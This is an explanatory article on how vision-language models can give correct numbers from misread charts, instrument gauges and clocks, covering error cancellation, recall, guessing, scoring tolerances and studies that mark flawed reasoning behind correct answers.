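# Getting right answers from wrong readings of data in quantitative AI assistance

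## How a misread chart can still give the right number

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. People give these models charts, gauges, tables and scientific images and ask for a number. Researchers test this skill with chart question answering, in which the model answers a question about a picture of a chart and a grader compares the answer with a key. The usual score is final-answer accuracy, the share of answers that match the key, regardless of how the model reached them.

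A model can misread a chart or table, or not use it at all, and still give the number in the answer key. The result is an ungrounded correct answer. A misreading is a false statement or belief about what the image or table shows, such as a wrong bar height.

### Four routes to 25 million

For example, a bar chart might show the populations of European countries without numbers on the bars. Germany's bar reaches 84 million and Italy's reaches 59 million. The question is how many more people live in Germany than in Italy, and the correct answer is 25 million.

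A model may reach the right number by reading the chart. It finds the right two bars, follows their tops across to the axis, gets 84 and 59, and subtracts. The person asking assumes the model did this.

It may also get both bars wrong. Suppose it puts Germany at 80 million and Italy at 55 million. Each reading is 4 million too low, so the errors cancel in the subtraction and the answer is still 25 million. This is called error cancellation, in which two or more mistakes offset each other and the result is right. It also happens when models read measuring instruments. The mistakes need not match exactly, because many chart tests accept any answer within 5% of the key, a margin called the tolerance. Readings of 88 and 62 million, for example, give 26 million, which is 4% too high but would still be accepted.

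A model can also answer from prior knowledge, meaning the facts and expectations it learned in training rather than the evidence in the chart. The populations of Germany and Italy are widely published, so a model that has learned them can subtract one from the other without reading the bars.

Finally, the model can guess. If the question offers 15, 20, 25 and 30 million as options, a random guess is right one time in four. A model can also combine these methods, for instance by reading Germany's bar and recalling Italy's population.

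Tolerance has a good justification, since nobody can read an unlabelled bar to the last digit. The team behind *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) checked how close people come, found that their estimates consistently fell within 2% of the true value, and set the margin there. Most of the field uses 5%. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists ChartQA, PlotQA and ChartBench among the tests that do, and reports that accuracy rises as the margin widens. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still uses the 5% rule, under which an answer ŷ counts as correct against a key y when

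|y − ŷ| / |y| ≤ 0.05.

The 5% rule works badly for numbers whose size has little to do with the precision a reader needs, especially years. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that the rule counts 1995 and 2008 as the same answer. If the correct answer is 2008, the rule accepts every year from 1908 to 2108. EvoChart requires an exact match for values that the chart states outright and keeps the 5% margin for values that a reader has to estimate. *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires an exact match for years. The right margin for ordinary bars is still unclear. If the question asks only for Italy's population, an answer of 57 million passes at 5% and fails at 2%, whether it is a slightly rough reading of the right bar or an accurate reading of the wrong one.

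### From pixels to a number

Vo (2026) divides vision-language models into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output, in the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*. The encoder typically cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what is in the patch and how it relates to the rest of the image. These vectors are called visual tokens, by analogy with the tokens (words or pieces of words) that language models process. Anthropic's Claude models use patches of 28 × 28 pixels, so a chart of 1000 × 1000 pixels becomes 1,296 visual tokens, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide. Many OpenAI models use patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so a 1024 × 1024 image becomes 1,024 tokens.

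A small connecting network then converts the encoder's output into the format that the language model uses for words. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, this network also compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into a single token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors then go into the language model's context like any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the image, the question and what the model has already written.

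The model doesn't have to measure a bar and store its height where someone could inspect it. It computes the characters "25" from a mix of the picture, the question and what it learned in training. The usual training objective doesn't separate these sources either. It scores the model on how well it predicts the next token, and *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that this gives the model no incentive to preserve the image content held in the visual tokens. Where the question alone makes the answer predictable, a model can do well in training without using the image. Many models do read charts well, but good performance in training doesn't guarantee it.

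Readers can look for a misreading in the model's written reasoning, the step-by-step text it produces before its answer. Sometimes the error is visible there, as when the text puts Germany at 80 and Italy at 55. Text with no visible error is weaker evidence that the model read the chart correctly, because written reasoning may not reflect how the model got its answer. A model could write "84 minus 59" because it measured two bars, or because it recalled two populations and described them as bars. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, says that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside the model. The same essay describes a 2025 experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant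 text and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task.

### What accuracy leaves out

In *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a bar chart of the populations of China and South Korea. A model that correctly answers "China" when asked which is larger may have compared the bars or recalled the fact. They call this source ambiguity. Further scoring on the same chart can't resolve it, so they use a counterfactual chart, whose data has been deliberately changed so that the right answer changes too. If South Korea now has the taller bar, the answer "South Korea" is evidence that the model used the chart, while "China" is not. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that standard accuracy in general has the same problem, because a high score does not distinguish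 models that saw the image from models that already had the answer from the question text.

A little algebra shows how large the effect can be. Let r be the chance that the model reads the chart correctly, and let s be the chance that it gives the right answer when it has not. Cancelling errors, generous tolerance, recall and lucky guesses all go into s. Accuracy A is then

A = r + (1 − r)s.

The first term covers correct readings, and (1 − r)s covers ungrounded correct answers. We now hold r at 0.70, so the model reads seven charts in ten correctly, and vary only the data.

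On familiar data, such as the populations of large countries, recall might supply the right answer for 80% of the failed readings (s = 0.80). Then A = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.94, and about a quarter of the correct answers (24 of every 94) are ungrounded. On new data there is little to recall, so s might be 0.05. Then A = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.715, and only about 2% of the correct answers are ungrounded. The model reads the charts equally well in both cases, but its accuracy is more than 22 points lower on the new data. Less famous data can also be familiar. Charts from published tests may have been in a model's training material, and *Chartographer* (2026) warns that scores on such tests may partly reflect memorization.

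Solving the formula for r gives r = (A − s)/(1 − s), but r is hard to recover from a published score, which gives A and usually not s. An accuracy of 94% could come from a model that reads 94% of charts correctly and never gets the right answer from a misread one, from the model above (r = 0.70, s = 0.80), or from a model that reads 40% of charts correctly with s = 0.90. A high s also makes improvements in reading less visible in the score. Raising r from 0.70 to 0.80 lifts accuracy by only 2 points on the familiar data, compared with 9.5 points on the new data.

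The simple formula assumes that a correct reading always gives a right answer, but a model can read 84 and 59 correctly and subtract badly, or read a surprising chart correctly and still answer from prior knowledge. If c is the chance that a correct reading leads to a right answer, the formula becomes A = rc + (1 − r)s. With c = 0.90 and the familiar data, accuracy falls to 0.87 and the ungrounded share of correct answers rises to about 28%. The simple formula is good enough to show the effect, but it can't give an exact r from a measured accuracy.

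It is also hard to measure s, because the natural test measures something slightly different. The no-image test asks the same question without the image and counts how often the model is still right. When Singla and colleagues ran it on six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), accuracy fell to between 1 and 9%, which suggests that recall and guessing contributed little on their questions. Errors can cancel only if there is a chart to misread, so error cancellation raises s but not accuracy on the no-image test. A misread chart can also lower s by steering a model away from a fact it would have recalled without the chart.

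### Chance level and the correction for guessing

Guessing is the only part of s that simple arithmetic can estimate. In a multiple-choice question with K options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/K. This is the chance level, and a score means little without it. *FactoryBench* (2026) notes that a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing when the chance level is 1/2, but is better than guessing when it is 1/4.

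A model can also guess a numeric answer correctly by chance when it has no options to choose from, though the odds are lower and harder to define. If the correct answer is 50% and the model guesses uniformly between 0 and 100%, a 5% relative tolerance accepts any guess from 47.5% to 52.5%, so the model will be marked correct one time in twenty on average.

School examiners met this problem long before AI researchers did, and their standard correction for guessing is still in use. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as

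FS = R − W/(C − 1),

where FS is the corrected score, R the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question. The idea is that a test-taker either has the answer or picks blindly. With four options, every three wrong guesses should come with one lucky right one, so the examiner takes off one point for every three wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers 200 chart questions with four options each and gets 155 right and 45 wrong. Its raw accuracy is 77.5%. The correction gives 155 − 45/3 = 140, or 70%. This exactly matches the r = 0.70 of the earlier example because the correction is the backwards formula with s set to 1/K. *MuseBench* (2026), a recent test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses the same expression, (A − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), under the name chance-adjusted accuracy.

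The correction depends on the assumption that people who don't know an answer guess blindly, which psychometricians have doubted for decades. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible". People often know enough to rule out an option or two. Frary considers someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can eliminate one wrong option on each. Guessing among the remaining three should yield 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7 points, whereas the expected score under blind guessing is zero. A vision-language model can gain points the same way on chart questions when prior knowledge makes some of the options absurd.

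The correction for guessing does almost nothing to remove the effect of full recall. Suppose the model with 94% accuracy on familiar data was answering questions with four options. The correction lowers its score to 92%, but the true rate of correct reading is still 70%. Most of the difference comes from answers the model already knew, and the correction only adjusts for guesses.

### Who needs the number to come from the chart

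A financial analyst uploads a company's new quarterly chart because this quarter may differ from the last. A model that relies on what it already learned about the company will be right in ordinary quarters but wrong when the results change. A scientist plots a measurement to find out whether it agrees with the accepted value. If the model supplies the accepted value instead of reading the plot, every experiment will seem to confirm it. An official who issues a flood warning from this morning's gauge readings has to be able to show which record the decision rests on, so even a correct number may not be enough if the model didn't get it from those readings.

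It is fair to care less about how a model reaches an answer when someone can check the result independently, as with a mathematical proof. Mitchell herself brings up AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which is useful even though nobody fully understands the statistical associations it relies on. In the same Quanta essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues that discussing what models can do is more productive than discounting it because of how they do it. But a person who asks a model to read a chart rarely knows the correct values, and usually asks for that reason. They can rely only on the model's record on other charts, which carries over only if s is about the same on theirs. Anthropic's guide says that Claude's positions and counts are approximate and tells users to verify its interpretations of images where the stakes are high. For a bar chart, that means checking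 both bar heights as well as the difference between them.

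## Measuring instruments: errors that cancel

A model reading a boiler's pressure gauge can't recall the answer as it can recall the population of Germany, because nobody has published this morning's pressure. It can still reach the right number through wrong readings. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence documented a case while building MeasureBench, a test of how well vision-language models read measuring instruments. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 2,442 images with a question. Of these, 1,272 are real images covering 26 types of instrument, including clocks, rulers, pressure gauges and water meters, and 1,170 are computer-generated images with random readings.

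An answer counts as correct if its number falls within an accepted interval and its unit is right. The best of the 18 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered correctly on 30.2% of the real images. It nearly always named the right unit (96.2%) but usually got the value wrong (30.7% correct). It got 80.2% of digital displays right, 31.5% of dials, 21.9% of straight scales such as rulers and cylinders, and 3.8% of instruments that combine several kinds of display. That is about 384 correct answers in total, of which 77 came from digital displays, which have no needle or tick mark to misjudge. Errors of measurement could have cancelled in the remaining 300 or so.

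### Scores in 2026

Those scores are from 2025 models, and results from 2026 vary widely with the pictures. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google's robotics model reads instruments correctly 86% of the time, or 93% when it can zoom in and run code. Its predecessor scored 23%. Google ran this test itself and doesn't give the number of images or how much error it allowed, so the 93% isn't comparable with the 30.2% on MeasureBench. Google has since released a successor. Hansen and Xu (2026) say in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the company tested it on ten types of instrument, including rulers and liquid thermometers.

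The figure is much lower for industrial scenes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2,922 tasks from real industrial monitoring for *InSituMeasure* and kept the stains, reflections and awkward camera angles. In its best of five runs, the top-scoring of 24 models got both value and unit right in 25.7% of the answerable tasks. The paper's examples of strong models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL) all date from 2025, so the newest ones may do better.

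The change is easier to follow with clocks. In Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, the top model scored 50.6% on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, while people scored 90.1%. By October, *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) was using AI models to read clocks in AI-generated pictures. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 put 96% of the dials in the same category. Agreement alone doesn't show that the readings were right, but the rest of the experiment suggests that most were. When the image generators had a drawn dial to copy, the readers, who didn't know the requested times, found all three clocks at those times in 75% of the pictures. Misreadings would rarely match the requested times by chance. The clocks were clean and well lit, though, and dials in a substation often aren't.

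### A wrong scale and a right volume

The MeasureBench case is a photograph of a measuring cylinder with blue liquid in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro starts its written reasoning from the printed numbers 60, 70 and 80. It then states that four short lines divide the gap between 60 and 70 into five spaces, so each space is (70 − 60)/5 = 2 mL and the lines mark 62, 64, 66 and 68. It places the surface of the liquid on the third line above 60 and answers 66 mL.

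The model's answer is correct, but it misdescribes the cylinder's subdivisions. Lin and colleagues attribute the right number to a later mistake that happens to offset this one. There must be a second mistake, because a model that starts from the right printed number but uses the wrong value per line can reach the exact volume only if it also has the wrong number of lines. The arithmetic in the text is correct, so a reader who checks the sums without looking at the cylinder will find nothing wrong.

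Lin and colleagues say such cancellation is frequent, but they don't count how often it occurs. They work through only one case, the cylinder. Counting would require someone to compare the reasoning behind every correct answer with its image.

Two errors in reading a measuring cylinder can cancel at one liquid level but not at another. Suppose the short lines are 1 mL apart and the liquid stands at 66 mL, on the sixth line above 60. A model takes each line to be worth 2 mL and misses three lines when it counts, so it gets 60 + 3 × 2 = 66, which is correct. If someone then adds 2 mL, the liquid rises to the eighth line. The model again misses three lines, counts five, and answers 60 + 5 × 2 = 70, when the cylinder holds 68 mL.

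If the liquid is on line n, the true volume is 60 + n and the model's answer is 60 + 2(n − 3), or 54 + 2n. The error is n − 6 mL, which is zero only on the sixth line.

| True volume (mL) | Lines the model counts | Model's answer (mL) | Error (mL) | Accepted at ±1 mL | Accepted at ±5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0 | 60 | −3 | no | yes |
| 64 | 1 | 62 | −2 | no | yes |
| 65 | 2 | 64 | −1 | yes | yes |
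| 66 | 3 | 66 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 67 | 4 | 68 | +1 | yes | yes |
| 68 | 5 | 70 | +2 | no | yes |
| 69 | 6 | 72 | +3 | no | yes |

The model's answers go up by 2 mL whenever the liquid goes up by 1. Anyone who can change the level by a known amount, or who has two photographs taken at known levels, can check for this by asking for both readings and comparing their difference with the true one. Subtraction reveals this error because the model has the scale itself wrong, whereas the errors for the Germany and Italy bars cancelled because both readings were too low by the same amount. The check misses any mistake that shifts every reading equally, such as always reading the upper edge of the liquid's curved surface instead of the bottom.

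With a single photograph, a user can ask the model how much each line represents and how many lines it counted, then check both answers against the cylinder. That would have caught Gemini's mistake. The check catches fewer mistakes when the model guessed, or when its written reasoning doesn't reflect how it got the answer.

### How much a tolerance lets through

In the invented example, the model gets both the value per line and the count wrong at every level, yet the 5% rule accepts all seven answers. The ChartQA benchmark made this rule common as "relaxed accuracy". The rule is generous here because the printed 60 accounts for most of the answer, and 5% of 60 is 3 mL. A model that ignored the short lines and always answered 65 would pass at any level from 62 to 68.

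MeasureBench sets its intervals image by image. One annotator records the range of acceptable readings, another verifies it, and a third settles disagreements. The ranges therefore depend on how fine the scale is: 245 ± 5 mL for one cylinder, 64 ± 2 psi for a pressure gauge, and 740.1505 ± 0.0001 cubic metres for a water meter. The 5% rule would allow about 12 mL on the cylinder and 3.2 psi on the gauge, which are at least the right order of magnitude, but it would allow 37 cubic metres on the water meter.

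A percentage tolerance also depends on the unit. Five percent of 20 °C is 1 °C, but five percent of the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 68 °F, is 3.4 °F, or about 1.9 °C. The same misreading can therefore fail in Celsius and pass in Fahrenheit.

Intervals set by hand still accept some misreadings. If the lines on that pressure gauge are 2 psi apart, a model can place the needle one full line too high and be marked correct. Some of this is unavoidable, since careful readers differ slightly too. Scoring the same answers at two tolerances at least shows how much the score depends on the tolerance. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) does this for clocks. On clean images, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 22.0% at a tolerance of 1 and 41.0% at a tolerance of 5 (apparently in minutes, the unit the paper uses for average error). Nearly half of the answers that pass at the wider tolerance fail at the narrower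 one.

### Ten past ten

A clock without a second hand can show 720 times to the minute. If answers within five minutes either way are accepted, 11 of these times pass, so a blind guess has about a 1.5% chance of passing. A model that guesses from prior knowledge can do far better, because clocks in photographs show one time more often than others. Watches in advertisements usually show 10:10, and Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues (2017), in *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches*, tested whether buyers like that time because the hands resemble a smile.

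Some vision-language models tend to answer "10:10" when asked to read a clock. On MeasureBench, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave that answer for 73% of the real clock images and 51% of the generated ones. GPT-5 gave it for 20% of the real clocks and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 12%, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout never did. Lin and colleagues excluded real clocks that showed 10:10, so the answer was essentially never correct on their photographs.

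When Cazzaniga asked 52 image generators for clocks without naming a time, 72% of the dials showed 10:10. A model that answered "10:10" every time would be right on 72% of those dials without reading the hands. In the earlier formula, where s is the chance of a right answer without a correct reading, s would be 0.72 on those pictures and close to zero on the MeasureBench photographs. A catalogue of watches set mostly to 10:10 would therefore be a poor test of whether a model can tell the time.

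Models also favor round numbers when reading other instruments. The true readings in MeasureBench are spread fairly smoothly, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers cluster at multiples of ten. In one example from Lin and colleagues, an ammeter (an instrument that measures electric current) reads 20 A. GPT-5 worked out that each line was worth 2 A, but placed the needle around the third line past 20 and answered 26. The smaller GPT-5-Mini considered 18, 20 and 22 and answered 20. Lin and colleagues class this as a guess that happened to be correct, and they attribute some of GPT-5-Mini's other right answers to guessing too. GPT-5-Mini scored 22.0% on real images, against 19.8% for GPT-5. The ammeter is a mild case of guessing, since all three candidates were within one line of the needle. The model had located the needle roughly, and a preference for round numbers may have led it to choose 20.

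Training can weaken these habits. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on 3,900 generated images in which clock times were evenly distributed. Its "10:10" answers on real clocks fell from 24% to 3%, and its overall accuracy on real images rose from 14.6% to 19.7%. The training rewarded a correct final number and unit and gave a small bonus for format, so a right answer from two cancelling errors received the same reward as one from a correct reading.

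### Why models misplace the needle

Lack of instruction isn't the main problem. When Lin and colleagues gave the models step-by-step directions for each type of instrument, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.6 points, GPT-5 gained 0.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained nothing. One electricity meter in the test has five small dials, and neighbouring dials turn in opposite directions. Three models correctly described how to read it and then misread almost every pointer.

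A larger language model didn't help either. The 7-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL have visual encoders of the same size, and they scored 14.6%, 11.7% and 14.5% on real images. This suggests that the problem lies in the visual encoder or in the step that passes its output to the language model, but the answers alone don't show which.

Tartaglini, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, examined the internals of three open models as they worked on plots. Some of the models gave wrong coordinates for individual data points, and these errors often carried through to the final answer. The researchers then used linear decoding, which fits a weighted sum to a network's internal numbers to find out what information they contain. They could recover the correct coordinates from the visual encoder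 even when the model answered wrongly. Performance improved substantially when they supplied the correct coordinates. They conclude that the information is lost between the encoder and the language model.

If that holds for gauges, the encoder may already encode the needle's position. It may not hold, because the three models are older and reading a fine scale may require more precision than locating a data point on a plot. Lin and colleagues lean towards the view that models need better visual encoding.

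Poor images explain some of the wrong readings. Shen and colleagues labelled the disturbances in their industrial images and found that 37.1% of the wrong values came from images with several disturbances at once, 20.7% from awkward viewing angles and 18.3% from partly hidden gauges. These shares would be better evidence about causes if they were compared with the same breakdown for correct readings, since a common disturbance will appear often among errors even if it does no harm. Models still scored low on MeasureBench, which excluded blurry and obstructed photographs. Printed text can also mislead models. When asked for the level in an oil gauge, many gave outputs containing stray letters and words such as "M" and "STOP".

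### Why longer reasoning helped little

Lin and colleagues ran six models with and without written reasoning, allowing up to 10,240 tokens of it. Reasoning barely improved accuracy, and for some models accuracy fell. They argue that reading an instrument depends on precise vision, which more text does not improve. Their example from another ammeter makes this plausible. The model puts the needle at 4.4 or 4.6, then closer to 4.6, then around 4.45, and finally answers 4.4. It never makes a new measurement that could decide between these estimates.

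ClockBench shows a larger effect in the wrong direction. On the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scores 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which reasons at length, scores 11.1%. The "Instruct" version of Qwen3-VL scores 39.4% and the "Thinking" version 14.4%. The models in each pair may also differ in training, so we can't attribute the whole gap to reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that changing how much the models reasoned made little difference.

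Extra steps seem more useful when they return to the image. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 first zooms in on the gauge, then marks points on it and runs code to calculate proportions and intervals. With these tools, its score in Google's test rose from 86% to 93%. Graesser and Xu don't say how often a right answer came with a misplaced point, but users who can see the points can check them. A marker beside the needle instead of on it reveals a misreading even if the final number is correct.

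## Marked reasoning: how many correct answers rest on misreadings

Lin and colleagues didn't count how often errors cancel, but other researchers have marked the errors in the written reasoning behind correct answers. In 2025, one team found errors behind about 45% of correct answers to puzzles, and another found them behind about 34% of correct answers to questions about mathematical figures. In 2026, a third team found errors behind about 16% of correct answers to physics problems without images. The physics team also checked whether each error mattered, and found that only about 1% of the correct answers rested on a faulty argument.

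### Two counts by hand

For *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) collected 150 diagrams from IQ-style tests. Most ask which shape completes a pattern. The puzzles need little outside knowledge, so recall is unlikely to help unless the puzzle itself was in the model's training data. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) did best, with 41% correct. Kanade and Ganu classified each error in its responses as visual, logical or arithmetical. They found a visual misreading in 29.0% of the correct answers and no error of any kind in 54.8%.

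The paper's percentages give the following approximate counts. A score of 41% on 150 puzzles means about 62 correct answers. Of these, 18 contained a misreading (18/62 = 29.0%), 34 were free of error (34/62 = 54.8%), and the other 10 had only logical or arithmetical errors.

These are small numbers. For a share p measured on n answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.29 and n = 62, this comes to 11 percentage points, so the true rate for puzzles like these could be anywhere from 18% to 40%. The margin on the 54.8% is 12 points. Both margins cover only the chance in which puzzles were sampled, and mistakes by the markers would add to the uncertainty.

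*MATHOPEVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models can match a figure, or a change to a figure, with the code that draws it. About 72% of the source figures are bar, line or pie charts, and the rest are geometric diagrams and function plots. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen responses that included written reasoning, 50 with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones. The paper reports that among the correct answers, "only 33%" had valid reasoning and 17% had wrong reasoning.

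Those figures make sense as percentages of all 100 responses, which gives 33 and 17 answers and accounts for all 50 correct ones. They can't be percentages of the 50 correct answers, because they would leave half of those answers unexplained, and 17% of 50 is eight and a half answers. So 17 of the 50 correct answers, or 34%, had flawed reasoning, with a margin of error of 13 points.

We don't know how many of those 17 were misreadings. The paper attributes 86% of failures to visual perception, 6% to misunderstood instructions, 6% to the output format and 2% to reasoning. These are 43, 3, 3 and 1 of the 50 wrong responses, so the breakdown probably covers only the wrong answers. Misreadings may well be common among the 17 too, but misreadings that still lead to a right answer may differ from those that don't.

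### Errors that don't matter

A response can contain an error that has nothing to do with its answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, using 79 physics questions without images from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. Of these, 154 reached the correct answer, but 24 of those (15.6%) contained an error.

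Any false statement about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the model's own earlier steps counted as an error, even if it was irrelevant or the model corrected it later. An unsupported but plausible claim did not count. The researchers then sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution. The third column below adds an invented equivalent for the earlier population chart (Germany 84 million, Italy 59 million).

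| Role of the error | Solutions | Equivalent on the population chart |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or part of an attempt the model abandoned | 8 | The model puts Germany at 80 million, then corrects this to 84 |
| Side remark that the answer doesn't need | 7 | It misstates the population of France, which the question doesn't involve |
| Wrong number or formula that leaves the result unchanged | 7 | It reads 80 and 55 million when the question is only which country is larger |
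| Failure in the argument for the answer | 2 | It reads the bars of two other countries, which also happen to differ by 25 million |

In the last two solutions, the models reached the right answer by luck. One question was how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the instrument's resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many eigenvalues (characteristic values of a physical system) lie below 14. The model wrongly assumed that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

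Two out of 154 is 1.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 4.6%. Yeadon and colleagues present the two cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how often this happens.

The distinction between harmless and substantive errors isn't always clear. In one of the seven solutions with an unchanged result, the model put the same wrong factor into both halves of a formula. The factor can only be 1 or −1, so multiplying it by itself gives 1 and the error disappears whatever the input. The cylinder errors in the previous section cancelled at only one liquid level. The two bar readings that were each 4 million too low fall between these cases. They give the right answer to any question about the difference between the two bars, but a user who then asks for the combined population gets 135 million instead of 143 million, which is 5.6% too low and outside the usual tolerance.

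### Why the rates differ

| Material | Correct answers marked | With any error | Share and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-test diagrams | 62 | 28 | 45% ± 12 |
| Mathematical figures and charts | 50 | 17 | 34% ± 13 |
| Physics problems in text | 154 | 24 | 16% ± 6 |

The most obvious difference is in the tasks. The physics questions had no images, so none of the 24 errors is a misread picture. The study can show how often a strong model makes a mistake on the way to a right answer, but not how often such a model misreads a bar in a chart.

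The models are also from different generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about two years old, and the named models in MathOPEval, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, are of a similar age. Vision was a serious weakness at the time. Kanade and Ganu later built a test of basic visual skills, such as counting shapes and completing outlines, on which people averaged 96.5% and the best model about 50%. Current models would probably misread fewer of the IQ diagrams, though the physics study can't confirm this.

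The answer format may matter even more, because it determines how often a model can be right by luck. On average, the models correctly answered 45.5% of MathOPEval's four-option multiple-choice questions across all the prompts tested. The correction for guessing assumes one lucky answer for every three wrong ones, so 54.5% wrong answers imply 18.2% lucky ones, or 40% of the correct answers. The markers found flawed reasoning in 34% of the correct answers.

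The same calculation applies to the IQ diagrams, where Claude got 88 wrong. If every puzzle had four options, guessing on the ones it couldn't solve would have added about 29 correct answers, or about 22 with five options. The markers found errors in the reasoning behind 28 correct answers. Luck alone could produce rates of this size, although the correction is crude and the match doesn't prove that the models were guessing. Yeadon and colleagues, by contrast, made lucky answers unlikely by keeping only questions that require an exact answer and removing those that a model could answer by recalling a fact.

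Finally, the studies counted different things. The 29.0% for IQ diagrams covers every misreading in a correct response, whether or not the answer depended on it. For example, a model might call a pentagon a hexagon in a puzzle where only the shading matters. There is little reason to expect the proportion from the physics study to hold here, which would make only one or two of the 18 misreadings substantive. A model usually starts its argument from what it sees in a diagram, whereas many of the physics errors were side remarks or abandoned attempts. The share of correct answers that depended on a misread diagram could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to about 29%.

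None of these studies gives a rate for charts alone. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger and coarser estimate. The researchers had GPT-4o check the reasoning in 15,282 responses from 15 small open models for seven kinds of failure, including visual hallucination, neglect of the image and skipped steps. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, responses with at least one failure still reached the right answer 45.9% of the time for models trained to reason at length and 47.5% for ordinary ones. On a set of purely visual puzzles, the rates were 23.0% and 8.4% respectively.

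The 46% figure resembles s in the earlier formula, the chance of a right answer without a correct reading, but the two differ because a skipped step counts as a failure without being a misreading. One of the seven failures, "lucky guess", is defined as a correct answer with wrong reasoning, so including it raises the figure. Still, 46% is high enough to suggest that models often answer correctly despite faulty reasoning about images.

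### How far to trust the marks

Deciding whether reasoning contains an error is harder than checking an answer against a key. In the physics study, subject experts marked 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models separately marked all 237 by debating each one. The experts and the AI models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named the step where the first error occurred, they chose the same one about half the time. The lead author settled the disagreements, deciding the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, so another marker could easily have counted 18 or 30 such solutions.

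The answer key can also be wrong. Of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. A model that reproduced one of these answers would still have scored a point.

Knowing the right answer can also make a marker less careful. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight AI models to find errors in the solutions, with and without the answer key. The key helped a great deal when the solution's answer was wrong, since a mismatch shows there is an error. It gave no measurable help when the answer was right but a step was faulty. The researchers then gave seven of the models a false key, which listed a wrong answer as correct. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact first error without a key. In 98 of those cases (55%), the same model passed the solution as free of error when given the false key.

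People may react the same way when they see that an answer is right. In the physics study, markers who had the answer key assigned the final labels, and the paper warns that this could have hidden subtle errors in correct solutions. GPT-4o also had the key when it labelled the 15,282 responses. The true rates may therefore be higher than the measured ones. Anyone checking a model's chart readings against a known result would do better to check the bar heights before looking at the result.

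Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, replaced the marker with a program, a kind of check that a later section takes up. Their benchmark, CRYSTAL, has 6,372 questions about images, 252 of them about plots. Each comes with a list of reference steps, 11.6 on average, which several AI models wrote with the correct answer in hand and a person then checked. The program converts every step into a vector that represents its meaning. It counts a step from the model's response as matched if its vector is similar enough to that of a reference step, and each step can match only once. The scores are

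precision = matched steps / steps in the response,

recall = matched steps / reference steps,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its precision was 0.925, which means that nearly everything it wrote resembled something in the reference solution, but its recall was 0.479, which means that it covered less than half of the reference steps.

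One example is a chart of a country's net national savings from 2005 to 2009. The question is how many years had savings above the five-year average, and the correct answer is three: 2006, 2008 and 2009. Google's Gemma3-12B put the average at 9.5% of national income (it is 6.3%) and the value for 2007 at 13.5% (it is 5.6%). It concluded that savings were above average in 2007 and 2008, and answered two. If it had also counted 2006, it would have reached the correct total, because wrongly including 2007 would have offset leaving out 2009.

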